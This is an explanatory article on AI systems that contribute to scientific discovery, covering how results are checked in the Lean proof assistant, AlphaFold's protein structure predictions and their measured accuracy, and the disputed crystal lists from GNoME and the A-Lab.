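# AI systems that make scientific discoveries beyond human capacity: the evidence so far and what it means for safety

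## What a machine discovery is, and how it is found and checked

A machine discovery is a new scientific result for which an AI system supplied a decisive step, though people often disagree about how decisive the step was. Since about 2020, AI systems have predicted protein shapes that nobody had measured, found faster algorithms, proposed new materials and drug candidates and, in 2026, written proofs of mathematical statements that had been open for decades or longer. People chose the problems, built the systems and usually did some of the checking.

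Each of these results begins as a discovery claim, when a company or research group announces that it has found something new. Verification comes later and settles whether the claim is correct, through proof checking, computation, experiment or expert reading. A result can pass every check even though nobody understands it yet, meaning that nobody can both explain why it holds and use its ideas on another problem.

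### Four senses of "beyond human capacity"

People who call a machine discovery superhuman may mean any of four things. The weakest is that no person had found the result before. This is true of every new theorem, including those that graduate students prove, and a result may be new only because nobody had tried to find it.

A bolder claim is that no person could have found the result in reasonable time. The evidence for this is always indirect, because it concerns what would have happened without the machine. A long record of able people trying and failing is good evidence, but a problem's place on a list of open problems is much weaker evidence if only three specialists ever looked at it.

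Third, it may be that no person can check the result unaided. The clearest case is the 17-million-line proof certified by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take more than six months. Finally, it may be that no person understands the result, whether or not anyone has checked it.

One of these senses can easily apply without the others. A pocket computer that multiplies two fifty-digit numbers gives an answer that probably nobody has ever written down, but there is nothing mysterious about it. A short program may sort numbers correctly on every test while its reader has no idea why it works. The first two senses matter most for the pace of science, and the last two matter most for whether people can supervise a machine's research.

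### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 could try the primes in order until the twenty-third, 83, divides it exactly. Someone given the factors can check them with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, without trusting whoever supplied them or knowing how they were found. The gap in effort between finding and checking grows quickly with the size of the number. For a suitably chosen 600-digit number, no publicly known method would let today's computers find the factors within a human lifetime, but a laptop can multiply them together in an instant.

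A trick also gives the factors of 8,051 in one line. The number is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Anyone who sees this can try the same idea on other numbers. Multiplying 83 by 97 verifies the factors just as well, but it doesn't show how to find them.

Some true answers have no quick check of this kind. The number 8,053 is prime, but to show that by trial division you have to test all 24 primes up to 89, though better methods exist for large primes. In general, a claim that something exists is easy to check once someone produces an example, while a claim that nothing of the kind exists needs an argument covering every case. Mathematicians call such an argument a proof, and a machine can check it if someone writes it out in small enough steps. Even then, the check may need a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the number theorist Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College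 London to look at 13 million lines of machine-written proof, his own computer ran out of memory, as he relates in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He could vouch for the code only after the company lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Most of science has no comparable way to check results. In materials science, somebody has to make the proposed compound and then identify what they made. A predicted protein shape has to be compared with a measured one. Checking is hardest in drug research, because only trials in people can show that a candidate works. These trials take years, and most candidates fail them.

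### Three ways in which the machines work

The first kind of system is a model trained to predict, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for protein structures. Developers collect examples with known answers, such as chains of amino acids paired with the protein shapes that experimenters measured. The model is in effect a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. It produces a guess for each example, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the developers test the model on examples they held back, then run it on cases that nobody has measured. The model gives no argument for its answers, so the reason to believe them is its record on earlier cases. That record is weaker evidence when a new case differs more from the earlier ones.

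A search guided by an evaluator needs only a way to score attempts, not known answers. For example, the goal might be to fit eleven equal squares into the smallest possible larger square. People write the evaluator, a program that checks that no two squares overlap and reports the side length of the enclosing square. The system starts from a poor arrangement, generates variants, scores them, keeps the best and generates new variants from those, perhaps many thousands of times. In recent systems a language model writes the variants, often as computer programs that construct an arrangement.

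Such a search can fail if the score does not guide the system toward better answers, or if it does not measure what people want. In the factoring example, learning that 79 fails does not reveal that 83 is close, so if the score is only a yes or no, the system has to guess. In the packing example, if the programmer forgets to test for overlap, the best-scoring arrangement will stack all eleven squares in one spot.

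Agents are the newest kind. An agent is a language model (a model trained on text to produce more text) that runs in a loop with tools. It receives a task and writes a next step, such as a literature search or a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats. Several agents can share a task, with one splitting the problem into parts, others attempting the parts, and others looking for errors.

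Mathematicians had already organised long formal proofs in much this way. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem, which maps every statement in the proof and what it depends on. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could pick a single goal from it. Agents do the same on a larger scale. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took eleven days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 30,300 intermediate theorems and using 29,500 of them. This was not a discovery, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but it shows how much routine reasoning such a group can do.

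These approaches can be combined. *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2024), a survey for mathematicians, could still treat neural-network search, theorem provers and language models as three distinct topics. Two years later, agents were using a theorem prover as an evaluator by writing proofs in its language and trying again whenever it rejected them.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people or machines write a proof as code and a program checks every logical step. The one that matters most here is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A very small example in Lean looks like this:

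```
theorem tiny (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := by simp
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement, which means "for every natural number n, n + 0 = n". The proof after the sign is a single tactic, a command that makes the computer fill in routine steps. Without tactics, even simple proofs can be very long. In Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, an interview from 2022, Buzzard estimated that expanding (x + y)² takes about twenty lines from the axioms, the unproved assumptions that mathematics starts from. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms takes more than 26,000 steps.

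The elaborator, a large and complicated part of Lean, first expands the tactics into a full proof in a minimal logical language. The kernel, a small program, then checks that proof and accepts or rejects it. Only the kernel has to be correct, because it should reject the result if the elaborator makes an error or an AI model writes nonsense. Using one program to check another is also less circular than it sounds because, as the Hindustan Times observes, AI models are fuzzy and statistical, while Lean's checker is an older and entirely literal kind of program.

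A new proof in Lean can cite any theorem or definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, instead of starting from the axioms. By Hales's count, Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. Translating ordinary mathematics into such code is called formalisation, and it used to be slow. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum that a one-page textbook proof could take days or weeks, even with all the concepts already in place. Hales dates the change to 2026, when AI systems began to formalise long proofs with little help.

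A reader who receives a finished Lean proof can also ask the software which axioms the proof rests on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists three acceptable ones, all standard in mathematics. Any other entry is a warning. For example, the command `sorry` lets an author skip a proof, but it adds its own entry to the list. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a few absurd lines as a checked proof of Fermat's theorem. The axiom list revealed the problem because it contained an extra entry, which meant that the proof relied on trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

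The kernel can fail too, as it did in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean and a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that the developers pushed a fix to the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

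In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He also doubted that storing huge proofs for rechecking was worth the burden. His objection weakened almost at once, when a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that the independent checker nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found.

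By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, credits both the program and the proof to Claude, working under heavy human supervision. Some trust is still needed, because the proof assumes that set theory is consistent and the compiler that builds the checker might have bugs. But a false proof would now have to pass several programs written in different languages. If they all accept a proof, an error is more likely to be in the statement than in the proof.

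### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code. No kernel can determine whether that statement matches the question people meant to ask, a property called statement fidelity.

Lean's arithmetic shows how the two can differ. The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so 2 − 3 has no answer among them. According to Lean's language reference, subtraction of natural numbers gives zero whenever the result would be negative. This makes the schoolbook rule a − b + b = a false for some natural numbers. If a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3, which is 3 rather than 2. Adding the condition that b is no larger than a makes the rule true, as does using integers instead.

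An error of that sort is fairly harmless, because the attempted proof fails and somebody looks for the reason. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are worse. In Lean, a theorem about natural numbers that begins "if a − b is less than 0, then" is true whatever comes next, because the condition never holds. Lean will correctly accept a very short proof of it, even though the proof is uninformative.

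Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that omits the word "positive". The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Without "positive", the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the code for it still compiles.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean, sorts errors in these statements by their source. Sometimes the original problem is clear but the translation is wrong. Sometimes the original leaves out a convention that specialists take for granted. Sometimes the original does not say what its author intended, which a Lean expert from another field is unlikely to notice. Repeated attempts to formalise one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems ended with a correction to its statement in words.

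AI systems cannot yet reliably judge whether a formal statement is correct. *AI4SLT* (2026), a paper on a library for the theory of machine learning, reports that three false target statements survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposing more drastic rewrites of the proof until a person constructed counterexamples. Those failures were a sign that something was wrong, but a wrong statement that happens to be provable would not have produced them. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) illustrates the general problem with a translator that turns "odd" into "prime": the Lean code may compile and still state something different from the sentence on paper. A Lean proof therefore does not by itself show that the accompanying article is correct.

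How much this matters depends on how long the statement is. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous problems, so a proof of one of those leaves little room for doubt. Other problems need concepts that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, that needed over 10,000 lines of new code before anyone could start on a proof.

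A tool called Comparator prevents a prover from changing the question unnoticed. Someone other than the prover writes a challenge file with gaps in it, and Comparator checks whether a submitted solution fills exactly those gaps. In a toy example from de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the challenge requires a number and a proof that it exceeds 37, and the solution supplies 38. A person still has to read the challenge file and decide whether it poses the right question.

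### Computer-assisted proof before 2020, and move 37

Mathematicians were already arguing in the 1970s about proofs too long for a person to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed by hand that any counterexample would have to contain one of nearly two thousand configurations, and a computer then ruled these out one by one. People had found the strategy and could explain it, but they could not check all the cases themselves. Many mathematicians also disliked a proof that relied so heavily on checking cases and gave so little sense of why four colours suffice. Georges Gonthier removed most of the doubt about correctness in 2005 with a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. His proof did not resolve the complaint about insight, which formalisation was never meant to address.

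The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pile in which greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computation. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales started a project in 2003 to formalise the whole proof. It finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of code. In March 2026, the company Math Inc. announced a machine-written formalisation of a related sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, which was also about 500,000 lines long before people and programs shortened it.

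In both of these cases people supplied the ideas and machines did the repetitive work. The best-known early example of a machine supplying the idea is from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 surprised expert commentators, and some of them thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo combined a network that had learned to predict human moves with a search through possible continuations. The network gave a probability of about one in ten thousand that a person would play that move, but the search still favoured it.

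"Move 37" has since become shorthand for a machine's idea that people would have dismissed. The comparison makes some later discoveries look better than they are. Nobody has proved that the move was the best available. The evidence for it is that the program won and that strong players came to admire the move after studying the position. They could appreciate it because it was a single move in a game they had known since childhood.

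Even experts may not check every detail of a long proof. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, asked the Lean community to check a theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen because he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details. Buzzard admitted to him that his study group at Imperial had skipped them. Johan Commelin led the team that checked the proof and found only minor corrections to make. According to slides by Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using the software to see what remained to be shown.

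## AlphaFold and the prediction of protein structures

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, of which cells mostly use twenty kinds. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades, the only reliable way to learn a protein's shape was to measure the real molecule.

To determine a protein's structure, researchers typically purify the protein, crystallize it and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single structure takes months to years of work, and that experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions with known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool,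 Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of work, experimentally determined structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

Protein sequences are much cheaper to obtain than structures, so biologists had tried for over 50 years to compute a protein's structure from its sequence. Some simulated the physical forces between the atoms, but this required too much computation even for medium-sized proteins, and the models of the forces were not accurate enough.

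The other approach used evidence from evolution. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 of a chain touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that flips one charge weakens the contact, and a second mutation that flips the other restores it. If the amino acids at these positions tend to change together across many species, they are probably close together in the folded protein, even though 67 others lie between them on the chain.

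### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a blind test in 2020, starts with this evolutionary evidence. It searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table called an alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position. One of the databases covers more than two billion sequences. A second table, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, so the table for a chain of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. Each entry is a set of numbers that encodes how the two positions relate.

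The network passes both tables through 48 processing blocks. In each block, patterns in the alignment change the entries for pairs, and the pair table affects how the network processes the alignment. The entries for different pairs must also be consistent with each other. If position A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be 30 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) Each block therefore adjusts the entry for a pair based on the triangles the pair forms with other positions.

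The last stage, the structure module, converts the tables into coordinates. It treats every amino acid as a rigid piece that can move freely, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and then repeatedly shifts and rotates them. Neighbours on the chain may separate during this process, which lets the module correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. The system then feeds its output back through the whole network several times.

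DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. The team then ran the network on about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures. The team did not program in a rule for scoring hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold much of a protein together, but the predicted structures contain them.

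AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own errors. For each amino acid it gives a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances to nearby atoms will match a measured structure. Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with the actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data and found a correlation of 0.76.

A second estimate, the predicted aligned error, applies to pairs of amino acids. It is the expected error in the position of one amino acid when the predicted and true structures are aligned on the other. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, both parts may have a pLDDT above 90 while their placement relative to each other is little more than a guess, which only the predicted aligned error shows.

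### The blind test of 2020

Developers who test a method on published structures can tune it towards the known answers, even when they are careful. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, avoids this problem by using proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve or have not yet made public. The experimenters provide the sequences, participants usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report that 97 research groups took part in the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020.

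The main score, GDT_TS, is based on the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, assessors calculate the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions, then average the four figures. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 96% and 100% would score 89. The overall fold is usually right if the score is above 50, and above about 90 the remaining differences may be no larger than experimental uncertainty.

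AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 targets, and other groups outscored it on only four. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. The organisers called the result a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins.

*AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes a CASP14 protein for which AlphaFold's prediction was probably more accurate than the structure experimenters had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance. Researchers used AlphaFold's model to guide a new analysis of the same data, and the revised structure scored better on other quality measures. For a different, highly mobile protein, the experimental structure fitted the data better than AlphaFold's did.

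Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI now offer more than 260 million predicted protein structures free of charge in their *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2.

### How confident predictions compare with experimental data

An X-ray experiment yields a density map, which shows where the electrons in the crystal are, and researchers then fit a model of the atoms to the map. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions for 102 proteins directly with such maps. They computed the maps without reference to the experimenters' own models but did use AlphaFold predictions in the process, so any bias would probably favour AlphaFold.

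The average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, while the experimenters' models reached 0.86. Part of the gap came from predictions that were right in detail but slightly warped overall. When the team bent each one to follow the experimenters' model, the correlation rose to 0.67. They also measured how far individual amino acids were from their positions in the experimenters' models:

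| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| For comparison: one protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold also made errors in the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and do much of the protein's chemistry. Among amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed clearly from the experimenters' model, and 7% were definitely incompatible with the map. When two crystals of the same protein were compared, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold was no more accurate on the amino acids that mattered most, the 733 that the original publications mentioned by name, of which 7% were also incompatible with the maps.

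These figures are consistent with CASP14, where the claim to rival experiment was mainly about the backbone. An error of 1 Å hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how a drug fits into a pocket. The figures also roughly match the error rates that DeepMind had estimated itself, so they do not show that the confidence score is broken. They do show that one amino acid in ten can be badly misplaced even where confidence is "very high". The sample was also favourable, since 86% of its amino acids scored above 90, compared with only 36% in the predictions for all human proteins.

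### Where the predictions are weak

Most of AlphaFold's weaknesses follow from how it works. It needs related protein sequences to compare, and Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

Many proteins also contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape to predict. In the predictions for human proteins, 42% of the amino acids have a pLDDT below 70, and Terwilliger and colleagues think many of these lie in disordered regions. A low score is useful there, but AlphaFold still outputs coordinates, and a reader who ignores the score may mistake the coordinates for a fixed structure.

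The effects of mutations are hard to predict for a different reason. A disease-causing mutation may change one letter in one row of an alignment with thousands of rows, so the predicted structure may barely change even if the real protein would no longer fold. But in the 2022 round of CASP, several groups correctly predicted a case in which a single mutation makes two copies of a protein swap parts.

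AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes ten such targets from CASP16, the 2024 round. The assessors counted five partial successes, only one of which included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

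AlphaFold 2's predictions also leave out any metal ions, drugs or other small molecules that a protein binds. The predicted protein structure is sometimes still correct. In one CASP14 target, AlphaFold 2 placed the side chains around a zinc ion correctly, although the prediction did not include the zinc.

### Structure prediction after AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* lists several similar systems from other groups, including RoseTTAFold All-Atom and the Boltz and Chai families. For proteins alone, AlphaFold 3 improved little on AlphaFold 2. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it slightly better on complexes of several proteins, but the difference disappeared when people ran AlphaFold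 2 many more times and chose among the results.

Accuracy scores for predictions of single proteins have hardly risen since 2022, probably because they have reached the limit set by experimental error. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that participants missed no folds in the 2024 round. Predictions of protein complexes are less accurate. Complexes between antibodies and their targets are especially hard to predict, probably because the two molecules share no evolutionary record of how they bind.

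With small drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 had a median error of just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider 1 Å a realistic standard for chemists, and roughly half of the predictions met it. But the test was fairly easy, since many of the molecules contained fragments that were already in the archive. The participants were much worse at ranking the molecules by how strongly they bind, and the measured structures did not help.

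CASP (2026) describes these results as a possible performance plateau and devoted the next round to problems that deep learning had not solved. In its call for targets, it advised experimenters that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 models it well. The first results came out at a conference in Rome in November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, including antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their structures. The supercomputer centre itself supplied the news, and a first place does not show how accurate the winning predictions were.

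Databases of predicted protein structures keep growing. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports almost two million new entries for protein complexes in the AlphaFold database, and Callaway and Naddaf's *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (2026) describes an open atlas built with another model, ESMFold2. General-purpose language models can now do related work too. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the models match specialised ones on most of the company's protein tests, including tests of designing new proteins, an ability that could also be misused. The models were still clearly weak at predicting complete structures.

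Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind has dissolved the group and that Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told her he was not surprised, since DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had passed that test.

### Whether prediction without a theory is discovery

Researchers with a laboratory and enough time could probably have solved any one of these structures, but they could not have solved all 260 million, which is about 2,600 times as many as experimenters had solved by 2021. Nobody can check all the predictions by experiment, either.

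AlphaFold did not produce a theory of folding. It predicts the final shape of a protein chain but does not explain why that shape is stable or how the chain reaches it. Jumper and colleagues extracted intermediate structures from the network. For one protein, the network found the final shape within the first few layers, while for a protein of the COVID-19 virus it kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end. These structures are steps in a calculation, and the paper does not show that the real molecules fold by the same route.

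AlphaFold's lack of a theory of folding arguably doesn't matter, because the problem was always to predict the shape. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, calls the result the realisation of a half-century-old dream. Physics also turned out to be less necessary than experts had thought. CASP added a category for refining predictions in 2008 because its organisers believed that only physics or something like it could achieve atomic accuracy. After the 2020 round, they wrote that this assumption seemed to be wrong. Many users don't need a theory either. Crystallographers often need a rough model of a protein before they can interpret their X-ray data, and *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases in which AlphaFold's prediction worked after every model based on a known structure had failed.

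Others think that explanation is the aim of science and that prediction is only a test of it. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) credits AlphaFold with "kindling deep questions about why we do science". This view also matters in practice, because a good theory should work even where data are scarce. RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, obeys the same physics as proteins and often folds too. But in 2024 deep-learning methods predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was already known.

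This is a weaker argument for theory than it first appears, because the older methods, which draw on physics, also failed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a lack of examples is the more likely cause. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. The practical case for a theory would be much weaker if many more measured structures were enough to solve the problem, but otherwise physics would look more important again. The best RNA group in 2024 had already combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3.

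AlphaFold established one general fact about nature: related sequences and the structures already in the archive contain enough information to determine the shapes of most single proteins. Nobody had demonstrated this before 2020. It is a real discovery, but it doesn't explain why proteins fold, and it depended on structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

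## New materials proposed by GNoME and made by the A-Lab

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known ones, has about 200,000 entries, some of them duplicates. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on systems that could extend the catalogue much faster. In one, Google DeepMind claimed that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures by calculation. In the other, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California claimed that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

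Independent assessors had confirmed AlphaFold's accuracy in a blind test. GNoME and the A-Lab underwent no such test, and chemists began to dispute the A-Lab's results within weeks of publication.

### How to predict whether a crystal is stable

Chemists predict whether a crystal is stable by comparing its energy with those of the other compounds its atoms could form. They state these energies in electronvolts (eV) per atom, relative to the pure elements, and a lower energy means a more stable compound.

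Suppose elements A and B each have an energy of 0, and the only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1.0 eV per atom. The four atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and two leftover atoms of A. The average energy of that mixture is (2 × −1.0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.5 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.45 eV per atom, it is 0.05 above the mixture and should decompose into it, but at −0.55 it would be stable.

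On a graph of energy against composition, straight lines between the stable compounds mark the lowest energy that any mixture of them can reach. Chemists call this boundary the convex hull. A candidate passes the stability test if its energy falls below the hull. It then becomes a new corner of the hull, which makes the test harder for compounds with similar compositions. For example, A₂B with an energy of −0.68 would pass at first, because the hull at that composition is at −0.67. But if A₃B is then found to have an energy of −0.55, the hull at A₂B drops to −0.70, and A₂B fails.

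The test is only as reliable as its list of competing compounds, and the calculations usually assume a temperature of absolute zero. A crystal above the hull may still last indefinitely if it has no easy way to rearrange. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly to matter in practice.

### GNoME's search

GNoME generates candidate crystals by swapping elements in known ones, or by starting from a chemical formula and trying random arrangements of the atoms. A neural network that treats each crystal as a graph of neighbouring atoms then predicts the candidate's energy. GNoME checks the most promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a much slower method that approximates the quantum mechanics of the electrons. Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* explains that the DFT results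 are then added to the network's training data, so the network gets better at choosing candidates for the next round.

DeepMind started from about 48,000 known stable crystals. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. The 2.2 million are structures that fall below the hull of previously known compounds. Many of these compete with one another, as A₂B and A₃B do in the example, and only about 380,000 remain on the hull once all are included.

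Both numbers were calculated using DFT, which evaluated candidates during the search and also served as the final check. A crystal did not have to be made to be counted.

### The A-Lab's experiments

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets. They corrected the paper in 2026 and retitled it *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals and their calculated properties, so they weren't a sample of GNoME's list, though the team cross-checked their stability against DeepMind's data.

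The team chose compounds that lay on the hull or within 0.01 eV of it and that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning they had no entry in the ICSD. They excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, and compounds expected to react with air. For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes, based on what had worked for similar compounds. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured how it scattered X-rays.

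Each crystalline compound scatters X-rays most strongly at particular angles, and these peaks help to identify it. One program picked the compounds whose simulated peaks best matched the measurement. Another adjusted the match, a procedure called Rietveld refinement, and estimated how much of each compound the sample contained. If the target made up less than half of the sample, a planning program looked for a better recipe. With CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, the first recipes produced intermediate compounds that released only 0.008 eV per atom when they turned into the target. The planner found a route whose last step released 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

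People chose the A-Lab's targets, filled the powder bottles and cleaned the sample holders, although Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, calls the lab "human-free". People also stepped in when the automated analysis fitted a pattern badly.

### Objections to GNoME's list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked whether the compounds on GNoME's list were credible, new and useful. They examined the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a public showcase, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870 stable structures.

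"We found quite a lot of things that were ridiculous," Cheetham told Nature in 2025. One entry that is hard to believe is TbSmF₃₀, which has thirty fluorine atoms for two metal atoms. Its predicted structure contains loose fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does. Other entries would be useless even if they exist. About 42,000, or 11% of the list, contain radioactive elements such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium.

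The most common problem, a subtler one, was that GNoME gave separate positions in the crystal to elements that would probably share them. Its entry for TbSmSeO₂, for example, gives terbium and samarium their own positions. Their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly occupy the same set of positions at random. The compound would then be a variant of a structure known since 1960.

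This happens because standard DFT calculations put a whole atom at every position and cannot represent a position shared equally by terbium and samarium. The calculations also describe materials at absolute zero, where disorder loses its advantage. When two metals share their positions equally and at random, the mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 eV. If half the atoms in a compound are such metals, that is 0.038 eV per atom, nearly four times the margin within which the A-Lab accepted its targets. An ordered arrangement has to save more energy than that to be more stable than the disordered one in the furnace.

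Artificial ordering also makes crystals less symmetrical, so it can be detected statistically. The two most common symmetry types in the ICSD account for about 16% of known structures but only about 2% of GNoME's list. The problem is therefore too widespread to be explained by which entries the two chemists happened to read.

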